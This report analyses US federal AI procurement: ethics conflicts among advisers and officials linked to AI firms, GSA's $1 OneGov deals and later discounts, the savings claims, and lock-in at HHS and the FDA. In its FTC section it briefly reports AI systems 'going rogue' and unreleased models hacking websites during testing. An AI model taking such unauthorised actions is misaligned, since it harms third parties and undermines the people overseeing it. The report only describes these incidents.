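The council's other members have much more obvious interests. Nvidia and AMD, whose chief executives are members, sell chips that are subject to export controls. Google was defending itself in several federal competition cases when its co-founder Sergey Brin joined. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) quotes Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who objected that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on. Google, Meta and Nvidia had also each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

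If the members are special government employees, as independent experts on such bodies normally are, another exemption lets them take part in general matters that affect their outside employer in the same way as the rest of its industry. This exemption does not cover their shares, and Zuckerberg, Huang and Ellison have most of their fortunes in the companies they founded. Huang would probably need a waiver to advise on a chip export rule.

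There is a good argument for giving the heads of Nvidia and AMD seats on the council. Very few people know as much about making advanced chips, and their interests are obvious to anyone who reads their advice. The council also cannot make binding decisions, as Rock-Torcivia notes. But the same argument could justify inviting the executives to testify without making them members, who decide what the council recommends.

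Better evidence on conflicted advisers comes from medicine. In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. At least one member disclosed a conflict in 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority in any of them. This supports the view that conflicted experts do limited damage on a mixed panel, but it is less reassuring about a council whose members almost all come from business.

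Disclosure can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not have to, and the people guessing did not discount it enough. The experiment was a laboratory game with small sums, and officials who hear from Nvidia every month may be better at discounting its advice. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that disclosure without recusal is enough.

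### Elon Musk and Emil Michael

In early 2025 Elon Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, as a special government employee while he controlled xAI, SpaceX and Tesla. The White House said he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict of interest, which left him to identify his own conflicts. His financial disclosure was confidential.

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DOGE was expanding the use of Grok in the government. The Homeland Security Department denied that DOGE had pushed its staff to use any particular product. Musk could have broken section 208 if he had personally promoted Grok to an agency that was considering buying it, but not if members of his team had acted without him. Even then, the appearance of a conflict would have been almost as bad.

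*Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), a report from Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lists dozens of questionable actions by Musk and people acting for him. It estimates that the enforcement cases agencies had open against his companies when Trump returned to office could have cost them at least $2.37 billion. Many of those cases later stalled or ended, but this is hard to interpret because the new administration was also dropping cases against other companies. The report is partisan, though it concedes that not all the actions it lists were illegal, while arguing that some may have been. The Pentagon announced its contract with xAI in July 2025, after Musk had left the government, so his position in office does not by itself explain the award.

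Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, owned xAI shares at the time of that award. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reported that he received a certificate of divestiture on 18 December 2025, seven months after taking office. The certificate lets an official delay capital gains tax on assets sold to comply with conflict rules. Four days later, the Pentagon announced a second agreement with xAI. Michael sold his stake for a reported $24 million, and the Pentagon says he followed the rules.

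These dates show that he had a financial interest in a supplier while his department was dealing with it. They do not show whether he took part in choosing xAI, which a breach of section 208 would require. According to Lazarus (2026), in February 2026 he became the Pentagon's most aggressive public critic of Anthropic, an xAI competitor, and accused Amodei of having a "God complex". He also argued that no private company should dictate the military's options, a position he could hold for reasons unrelated to his former shares.

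### Richard Fontaine and Anthropic's trust

Richard Fontaine's conflict of interest is mainly one of divided loyalties. He runs a think tank that publishes research on AI and defence policy, and he is also an Anthropic trustee and a member of the company's council. There is no public sign that he has given up any of these posts. According to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment as a trustee, he also spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

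The financial stake appears to be small, since the trust's shares carry only limited economic rights (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). But a think tank's readers expect its research on AI policy to be independent, and a trustee has a duty to a trust that helps govern an AI company. Export controls, military use and safety testing all matter to both organisations.

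Jason Matheny, an earlier trustee with a similar conflict, left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Matheny is the head of RAND, another research organisation that advises on defence. His departure does not show that Fontaine has acted improperly, and Fontaine may be able to manage the conflict by disclosing his posts and staying out of particular projects.

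No federal ethics statute covers these posts, because they are all private. If Fontaine rejoined a government advisory board as a special government employee, section 208 would count the financial interests of the think tank and the trust as his own. His role on the company's council, paid or unpaid, would be harder to classify, because the statute lists employees, directors and trustees but not outside advisers.

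Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken joined Anthropic's council while serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission recommends policies that can affect AI companies, including policies on technology exports. Section 208 does not cover the commission because it is part of the legislative branch, so any recusal depends on other rules and on the members themselves.

People can also move from overseeing a company to working for it. According to Anthropic, Tino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and later left the trust to join the company. A trustee who wants a job at the company has a reason to favour directors its executives like, although there is no evidence that Cuéllar did so.

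### From government to the company

Public officials have the same temptation. Section 208 requires them to stay out of matters affecting a company once they begin negotiating with it for a job, but it does not require this of an official who only hopes that OpenAI will hire them in two years.

Section 207 permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial part. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their responsibility in their final year. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for a year, and the most senior may not do so for two. Biden's ethics pledge had imposed longer limits on his appointees, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

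These rules restrict only contact with government, so a former official can usually join a supplier the day after leaving and tell its sales staff how the old department makes decisions. A narrow exception bars officials who held key roles in awarding contracts worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the winner for a year. A separate law bars the highest-ranking retired generals from lobbying the Pentagon for two years, but it allowed General Paul Nakasone to join OpenAI's board four months after he retired.

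Joel Meyer's move from government to Anthropic was more ordinary. He worked on strategy at the Department of Homeland Security, where he implemented its first AI task force, and now heads Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies, according to *Joel Meyer*, a profile from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. General policy work of this kind does not trigger the permanent ban, and nothing in the profile suggests a breach.

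Companies may hire former officials for their knowledge of what agencies need, which also helps the agencies, but they may also be paying for the officials' contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in a 2012 study that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much as before, so clients must have been paying partly for access. The study covered Congress, and access may matter less when an agency compares products by testing them.

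### Companies that help write the rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, has long-standing rules to prevent organisational conflicts of interest in contracting. A contractor that writes the complete specifications for a competitive purchase normally may not supply the product for at least the first production contract. Contracting officers must also watch for suppliers that would evaluate their own products or have an unfair advantage from inside information. Congress ordered an update to the rules in 2022, and regulators proposed one in January 2025.

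The specification rule has two large exceptions. A company may describe its own product at the government's request, and industry representatives may help an agency prepare specifications if officials supervise them. Without these exceptions, agencies could hardly buy frontier models, because the developers know best what the models can do. But the rules apply only to purchasing. If a developer helps the government design a safety test under a voluntary research agreement, and agencies later use the results to choose a supplier, the developer has influenced the purchase without writing a specification.

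In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg helped write a more general set of rules, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026) first reported, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, where he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support from other executives. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed it on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

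*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that the one-page accord asks developers for four layers of safety controls but has no penalties or deadlines. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Tech leaders sign accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company is unlikely to draft heavy penalties for itself. But administration officials also helped shape the text, and a stricter draft might have had fewer signatures. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept.

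None of this broke the rules on organisational conflicts, because the accord is not a purchase. Lobbying law requires companies to report their spending and the subjects they raise, but not to publish the drafts they send to officials. The public learned who had written this draft from press reports that cited unnamed sources.

### The trade commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced the day after the signing that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Ruberry called the investigation the first major US regulatory action after reports of AI systems going rogue (*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). It had begun that summer, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

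*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that on 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. GSA announced its expanded agreement with Anthropic the next day, and had reached a new agreement with OpenAI in September. The government was thus encouraging its staff to use the two companies' models while it investigated whether the companies had misled or harmed consumers.

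When the government is both a developer's customer and its investigator, agencies that depend on the developer's model might want the FTC to treat the developer leniently, or officials might use the investigation to get better prices or contract terms. The conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, addresses neither risk because it concerns individuals' finances, and either could happen without any official gaining financially.

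Keeping the buyer and the investigator in separate agencies offers some protection, but the administration has weakened that separation. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, whose department buys AI and was in court against Anthropic, are two of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. The group coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Ferguson was also in the room when the companies signed the accord (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Congress designed the FTC as an independent, bipartisan commission, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

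The subpoenas are evidence against the first suspicion, since federal business did not protect either company from them. The evidence for the second is thin. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. But the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI too, and its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. The agency also had ordinary reasons to investigate, because unreleased models had hacked websites during testing. The companies can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow its demands for documents. If they still refuse to comply, the FTC has to persuade a federal judge to enforce the demands.

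## Nominal prices and discounts

In the autumn of 2026, GSA negotiated discounts with OpenAI and Anthropic while the FTC was investigating both companies. Each agency had paid $1 for the previous year, and the new discounted prices were higher for most agencies. Google and xAI still charged less than 50 cents.

### How a OneGov agreement works

A company that wants a OneGov agreement proposes a limited-time offer to GSA. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) asks for a list of the company's products, the proposed discount and a clear projection of what the government will save. GSA checks that the offer at least matches the company's other discounts and is open to every eligible customer, then negotiates with the companies it selects. GSA wanted offers to last until 30 September 2027 or later, and ideally until the end of the current administration, when it published these criteria in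 December 2025. The first AI offers predated the criteria and were all shorter.

Once an agreement is in place, agencies place their own orders, normally through the Multiple Award Schedule and often from a reseller. GSA had promoted OneGov as a way to deal directly with manufacturers, but in September 2025 Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* noted that only two of the 13 OneGov suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, had their own Schedule contracts. GSA's *OneGov IT* describes the use of resellers as transitional and says agencies must still follow the ordinary rules on quotes and competition.

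By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for the AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. If each order cost a dollar or less, the companies collected little more than $120 in total. Government Executive (2026) reported that the buyers included the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State.

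### The first offers

| Developer | Price | Announced | Products | Original duration | Who could order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 6 August 2025 | ChatGPT Enterprise | One year | Federal agencies |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 12 August 2025 | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | Up to one year | Civilian agencies, Congress and the courts |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 21 August 2025 | Gemini for Government | One year, with the offer open through 2026 | Federal agencies |
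| xAI | $0.42 per agency | September 2025 | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | 18 months, to March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Sources differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or $1 per user. Reporting an update to GSA's website, Will (2026) gave the price as per user in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and Wilkinson also gave a per-user price. But GSA promised "Access for $1 Per Agency" when it announced the deal. Carahsoft, the distributor that sold the offer, also gives a price per organisation in the buyers' guide in its *GSA OneGov Initiative*. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* lists the price as "$1 per agency (unlimited seats)".

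The price was therefore $1 per agency. The confusion may have come from GSA's website, which in May 2026 also listed OpenAI's offer as $1 per user, contradicting GSA's own announcement. An agency of 10,000 people would pay $1 a year at the per-agency price and $10,000 at the per-user price, compared with $1.8 million a year at OpenAI's standard licence fee of $15 per user per month.

The nominal fees covered less than the announcements suggested. GSA said that agencies would get Anthropic's "frontier models", but Carahsoft's terms allowed only Haiku and Sonnet, which are smaller and cheaper than Anthropic's Opus models. OpenAI gave agencies unlimited use of its advanced models for 60 days. After that they had to buy credits, according to Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*. Introductory training was free, but larger training and support packages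 cost extra.

xAI lent engineers to help agencies install Grok, but an agency that wanted higher usage limits or a version aligned with federal security standards needed a different subscription, as GSA explained. Google's standard package covered 1,000 users, and the company added more at no charge during the promotion. Afterwards, customers had to renew "at a per user price", according to Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*.

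OpenAI's offer ended on 30 September 2026 for every customer, so an agency that joined in July had less than three months at the nominal price. Anthropic's offer was first due to end on 10 August 2026, according to Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*. Anthropic later moved the date to 30 September and then to 31 October.

### Discounted usage charges

GSA called its September 2026 agreement with OpenAI the start of the next phase of its AI strategy. Agencies pay half the normal usage charge for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no minimum order, and OpenAI waives the $15 monthly licence fee. Government cyber defenders can use OpenAI's Daybreak Blue security service at half price, but pay the full commercial price for Daybreak Red, which supports more advanced work such as confirming that attackers could exploit a flaw.

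GSA's website lists conditions that the announcement leaves out. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and savings, and GSA will review progress after a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). The agreement also has "most-favored pricing protections", which normally bar the supplier from giving comparable customers a better price. The blog points out that neither the announcement nor the website summary gives the price per token to which the 50% discount applies.

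Anthropic's new agreement followed on 27 October. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) describes a 40% discount, with no minimum order, on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the company's API, which lets an agency's own software use a model. Anthropic reported that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. It therefore began charging for each token only after staff were using Claude much more.

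Both companies opened their new discounts to state, local and tribal governments, which had not been eligible for the federal nominal prices. OpenAI's discount runs to 31 December 2028 and Anthropic's to January 2029, when Trump's term ends. Those dates match GSA's preference for offers that last as long as the administration.

After a first extension to 15 November, Google agreed to keep charging its nominal price of $0.47 per agency until 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). The deal also takes 20% off Google's own cloud services. xAI's original terms still apply. GSA's price list *Buy SI*, updated on 25 November 2026, lists Grok at $0.42 per agency until March 2027.

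Meta is missing from that list, although MeriTalk counts it among the companies with OneGov deals. Briefly's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* describes Meta's deal as discounted access to its open source models. Organisations could already download Meta's Llama models without a licence fee, so there was no obvious price to discount, though an agency still has to pay for computers to run them. GSA's price list gives no current price or end date for Meta.

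| Developer | Terms in December 2026 | End date | Who may order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off usage, no licence fee | 31 December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

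For a few months, until March, an agency that finds its ChatGPT or Claude bill too high can move work to Gemini or Grok for less than a dollar, which gives agencies some bargaining power.

### The savings claim

GSA said in September 2026 that OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion. It attributed $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements that had expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. The federal government has fewer than 3 million civilian employees, so the 3.5 million must include military personnel or contractors, or count some people more than once. The figure also measures access rather than use.

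A GSA spokesperson explained how the agency calculates savings in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). GSA takes the standard commercial price, subtracts the price agencies paid and multiplies the difference by the quantity they bought. Where it has no transaction records, it adds savings reported by suppliers. The spokesperson called the result "estimated cost avoidance", a more careful term than the "cost savings" in GSA's announcements.

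Under this method, almost the entire list price of a product sold for $1 counts as a saving. Suppose an agency uses such an offer to give 10,000 employees a tool that normally costs $180 a year each. GSA would record a saving of about $1.8 million. If the agency would otherwise have bought only 1,000 licences, it saved about $180,000. The other 9,000 licences may well be useful, but the agency would not have spent the remaining $1.62 million on them anyway.

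The calculation is more reliable for software that agencies were already buying, such as Adobe's or Microsoft's. If an agency needs the same licences every year and their price falls by half, it actually spends less. Most agencies had previously spent little or nothing on frontier models, so there is little to compare with. The $280 million that GSA attributes to products other than AI is therefore the more convincing part of its total.

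The average of $400 also looks high, since OpenAI's standard licence fee in September 2026 was $180 a year. But that fee excludes usage, list prices may have been higher in 2025, and some employees had access to several tools. GSA would have to publish the prices and quantities to show which explanation is right.

GSA officials argue that their savings total may be too low. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said some agencies might have used OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). The total might not include savings from those contracts. An earlier column in the same publication was much more sceptical. It compared GSA's projected savings to contract ceilings, which the government rarely spends in full. The columnist had asked GSA for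 contract numbers to track the spending but did not get them.

Discounts on usage create a new problem because the reported saving grows as agencies spend more. When the government pays half price, for example, each dollar it spends also counts as a dollar saved. Anthropic estimates that its new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If it measured this saving against list prices, a 40% discount implies the government would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude and pay $1.5 billion for it.

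### What an agency might pay

The following illustration is not a forecast. It assumes an agency with 10,000 staff who each work 220 days a year. GSA's announcements give no price per token, so the example uses Anthropic's published price for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Newer models may cost more or less, and the bill would change in proportion.

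| Daily use per person | Yearly nominal fee | Yearly usage at list price | With 40% off | With 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 | $1 | $99,000 | $59,400 | $49,500 |
| Medium: it reads 100,000 and writes 10,000 | $1 | $990,000 | $594,000 | $495,000 |
| Heavy: it reads 1 million and writes 100,000 | $1 | $9.9 million | $5.94 million | $4.95 million |

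For medium use, reading costs 30 cents per person per day and writing costs 15 cents, which comes to $990,000 for 10,000 people over 220 days. Light use might mean asking a few questions about a short document, and medium use might involve several long reports. Heavy use is more typical of a programmer whose AI agent rereads the same files all day. AI developers often charge less for text that a model rereads, so the bill for heavy use could be well below the figure in the table.

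The nominal fee is not quite comparable either, because it did not cover some of the most capable models and, for OpenAI, covered unlimited use of advanced models for only 60 days. A heavy user would probably have needed paid extras even in 2025.

Few agencies would have 10,000 heavy users. If 90% of 10,000 staff were light users, 9% medium and 1% heavy, the yearly bill would be about $277,000 at list price, or $166,000 with 40% off. The 100 heavy users would account for more than a third of the bill. An analyst at the research firm Forrester, quoted by Wilkinson, warned that a few "power users" run up much of the cost. Another research firm, Gartner, told customers that usage-based bills are hard to predict because suppliers do not make clear how they count tokens.

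An unexpected bill poses a legal as well as a financial risk to an agency, because federal law forbids officials from committing more money than Congress has provided. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. OpenAI has promised to supply usage estimates and spending controls.

For light users, OpenAI's waiver of the licence fee matters far more than the 50% discount. The fee would cost this agency $1.8 million a year, while half-price usage would cost $49,500. Because $49,500 is above the $15,000 threshold for comparing quotes, the agency would have to compare OpenAI with its rivals, which the $1 price had made unnecessary.

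### Gift, trial, buying-in or predatory pricing

The $1 offers most resemble free trials, although the companies recorded them as sales. They also meet half of the federal definition of buying-in. There is much less reason to call them gifts or predatory pricing.

A **gift** is something given without getting anything in return. Federal agencies need authorisation from Congress to accept gifts, because donors could otherwise add to budgets that Congress has deliberately limited. The $1 offers were contracts with a price, and American courts seldom ask whether a price is adequate. The companies also gained users, experience of government work and a chance to win later contracts. The offers would still be sales even if the companies' executives also wanted to help the country.

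The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to accept "voluntary services", except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The ban is largely meant to stop people from working for the government without a contract and then demanding payment. The Government Accountability Office therefore permits free services if the supplier agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment. In 2004 it approved a GSA plan to hire property brokers who would charge the agency nothing and collect their commissions from landlords. The engineers xAI offered and Anthropic's technical support appear to meet this condition because the companies supplied them under fixed-price agreements.

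**Predatory pricing** is an antitrust offence. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove that a company priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and was likely to recover its losses later by charging more than a competitive market would allow.

The $1 price was almost certainly below cost. At the list prices in the example, 10,000 light users would use up $1 in about a minute of their first eight-hour day. Even if the developer's cost were a tenth of the list price, the dollar would last about 11 minutes.

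Recovering the losses through monopoly prices would be much harder. Four large developers made nearly identical offers within two months, so none could expect to drive out the others. Google and xAI were still charging less than 50 cents when OpenAI and Anthropic began to charge for usage. A small AI company with no other income could not match such prices and might lose federal customers, but antitrust law would still require proof that competition as a whole was likely to suffer.

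Federal purchasing law has no special test for a **free trial**. In ordinary business, a free trial lets a customer use a product for a limited time at little or no cost and owe nothing more unless it decides to buy. The OneGov offers had these features. FedScoop reported that OpenAI said agencies would have to sign a paid agreement or stop using ChatGPT Enterprise when the one-year offer ended. Its subscriptions did not renew automatically. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said agencies had wanted to try new technology before committing to a long purchase.

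These trials were unusually large, however. GSA advises buyers to test AI tools with a small group first, but the $1 price gave agencies no financial reason to do so, because access for a whole department cost the same as access for ten people.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines **buying-in** as making an offer below expected costs with a plan to recover the loss from the government later. The company could raise the price of the same contract, for example through unnecessary changes, or win follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The regulation does not ban low bids, but it directs contracting officers to prevent suppliers from recovering losses in these ways and to seek price commitments that cover as much of the programme as practical.

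The offers fit the first part of the definition of buying-in because they were below any plausible cost, but the second part is harder to establish. The companies clearly hoped for later revenue and have received some. FedScoop reported that the Transportation Department signed a five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, which Google and Carahsoft executives said the OneGov savings had made possible. The health department gave Anthropic a contract without competition. But later sales are evidence of buying-in only if their prices are artificially high, and the new usage prices are 40% to 50% below what the two companies normally charge.

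Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the risk is real. FedScoop quotes her argument that nominal prices make a deal look safe while its "true economics" arrive later, when the agency has less power to negotiate. She also pointed to the regulation's warning about prices below cost. An agency can lose bargaining power in this way even if its supplier planned nothing improper.

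GSA seems to have done little in 2025 to follow the regulation's advice on price commitments. In December, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, told FedScoop that he did not think the renewal price would be $1 and that he expected suppliers to justify their next prices with figures for usage and running costs. That he was still predicting the price suggests GSA had not negotiated it in advance. Contracting officers also have limited means of checking for buying-in when they purchase commercial software, because they generally cannot demand certified data on the supplier's costs.

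The 2026 agreements offer more protection because they fix a discount for over two years. But the discount is a percentage, so if OpenAI doubled its list price, agencies would pay twice as much per token and still get 50% off. The most-favoured clause should stop OpenAI from raising prices only for the government, but probably not from raising them for everyone. GSA has published no price for the period after December 2028.

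## When a cheap trial becomes dependence

An agency that can easily move to a rival supplier has less reason to worry about price increases. Vendor lock-in is a customer's inability to change supplier without unacceptable cost or disruption. The cost of moving, which economists call a switching cost, limits how much extra a supplier can charge. If moving would cost an agency $500,000 and it expects to use the product for two more years, the supplier can charge up to $250,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the agency would save money by leaving. An agency that stays because it prefers the product is not locked in, though outsiders may find it hard to tell why it stayed.

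Within weeks of the first one-dollar offers, a competitor predicted lock-in. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported that the software company Ask Sage had challenged both deals at the Government Accountability Office. Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, also claimed that the deals broke rules on security, pricing and competition. The company's business is helping organisations navigate AI products, so it had commercial reasons to object to near-free access.

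After cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked technology companies for help, and Microsoft gave agencies free security upgrades for a limited time. Many agencies then began paying to keep the upgrades because replacing them would have been expensive. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) treats this as a warning about the discounted AI offers. But the upgrades protected Microsoft products that agencies already ran, so they were harder to replace than a separate chatbot.

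### What ties an agency to a model

| Tie | How it forms | How hard it is to move |
|---|---|---|
| Chats and files | Staff build up projects in the supplier's workspace | Easy if the supplier offers an export, though staff may have to rebuild projects by hand |
| Habits and training | Staff learn one product's strengths, faults and menus | Slow, but general skills carry over |
| Prompts | Staff adjust their instructions until the model answers well | Easy to copy, slower to test on another model |
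| Connected data | Engineers link the model to the agency's documents and databases | Moderate, and harder if the links use the supplier's own software |
| Automated workflows | Other software acts on the model's answers | Hard, because small changes in the answers can cause errors elsewhere |
| Security approval | An official authorises a product for certain kinds of data | Often months, unless the rival already has approval |

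Testing is often the expensive part of switching models. A prompt that makes one model list every side effect in a drug study may cause another to omit some. An agency that has kept a set of past cases with known correct answers can run them through a new model and count the errors. Without such a set, it has to rely on the impressions of staff, who are used to the old model.

Connecting a model to an agency's data usually involves retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the agency's documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The software finds these passages using a separate embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Different embedding models produce incompatible numbers, so an agency that replaces its embedding model must process every document again.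 But it can often keep the embedding model and change only the model that writes the answers.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who warned about the true cost of nominal prices, thinks habits matter most. She argued in August 2026 that the one-dollar deals may not have created much technical lock-in, but that behavioural lock-in had already arrived. She told a webinar that she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it, FedScoop reported. The same article cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Some staff might therefore keep using a favourite model without permission after losing access to it, which would also create a security problem.

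### The health department's continuity award

The Department of Health and Human Services gave its workforce Claude in December 2025 under the $1 offer. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. He allowed them six months, but the health department ended general access on 2 March, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that ChatGPT and Gemini remained available for "authorized mission-related use".

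A federal court then blocked the ban, effective 2 April. GSA restored Anthropic's products the next day, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By October the health department was using Claude again, and the nominal price was about to end.

On 19 October the department gave notice that it intended to make Anthropic a "limited continuity of services award" without open competition. It described this as an interim step before a competition among suppliers. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department's reason for considering only Claude: "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment".

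This reasoning is nearly circular, since only Claude can continue a Claude deployment. The department listed much more general needs: chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access for other applications and administrative controls. ChatGPT and Gemini offer all of these, and in March the department had told its staff to use those products instead.

Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She said that if switching had become too difficult or expensive, the department had negotiated poorly despite many warnings. She summarised its attitude as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going", which she did not consider a normal justification for avoiding competition.

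The Competition in Contracting Act supports her on one point, because it bars agencies from using a lack of advance planning to justify a sole-source award. The department always knew that the offer was temporary, and an extension had already given it extra time. It had also started to plan by June 2026, when it proposed short, fixed-price pilots of rival models, each with up to 1,000 users and an option to expand to 10,000, according to Washington Technology's *HHS to pit AI vendors against each other in parallel pilots* (2026). It wanted evidence of how staff used the tools before it chose long-term suppliers, but four months later it was still not ready to choose.

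The department has a reasonable defence. Its staff had already lost Claude once that year. Without an interim contract they would have lost it again in November, and they might have had to learn it a third time if Anthropic then won the competition. Some staff also had good reasons to prefer Claude. One employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of the department, told NOTUS that there was "no substitute" for it in serious scientific work.

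The strength of this defence depends on how long the interim lasts. The Government Accountability Office examined 29 such "bridge" contracts in 2015 and found that six had run for more than three years. FedScoop's report does not give the length or value of the health department's award, and there is little public sign of whether the department has signed it or opened the promised competition.

The cost may be modest. If 60,000 staff, roughly the workforce the department planned after its 2025 cuts, used Claude like the mixed group of light and heavy users in the earlier illustration, the department would pay about $1 million a year after a 40% discount. The actual cost could easily be several times higher or lower. A week after the notice, GSA announced its new agreement with Anthropic, which has no minimum order. The department could therefore have bought small amounts of Claude until its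 competition ended, although it would normally still have had to compare rivals or justify not doing so.

### Elsa's move to Gemini

The FDA launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help its scientific reviewers, investigators and other staff. Elsa originally ran on Claude, in Amazon's government cloud. When Trump's order came, the FDA began moving it to Google's Gemini.

This change was harder than closing a chatbot account. *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes a custom system, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, with its own document stores, embedding models and prompt templates tuned to Claude. Chew and Yang argue that the FDA would have to rebuild and retest how Elsa retrieves, interprets and summarises documents. The agency might also have to move Elsa to Google's cloud, which would require new security checks.

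Chew and Yang advise drug companies on how to protect themselves when dealing with the FDA, and their article warns of risks rather than reporting what the agency did. Some of the work may already have been finished when the health department ended general access to Claude. That day, a banner on an internal FDA website told staff that Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its main model. Claude stayed available in Elsa for the time being, so reviewers could compare the two. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 to all its staff, calling it a significant upgrade in its announcement, *FDA Expands AI Capabilities and Completes Data Platform Consolidation*. Changing the model evidently did not stop the FDA from developing the tool.

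There is little public evidence on whether the change made reviews slower or less accurate. The employee who spoke to NOTUS said that the FDA had spent a year teaching reviewers to write prompts, and that losing Claude would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". This was one person's prediction on the first day, and much of that training should carry over to Gemini. The State Department's experience suggests that a quick switch can mean accepting an older product. It moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had information only up to May 2024, according to TechRadar.

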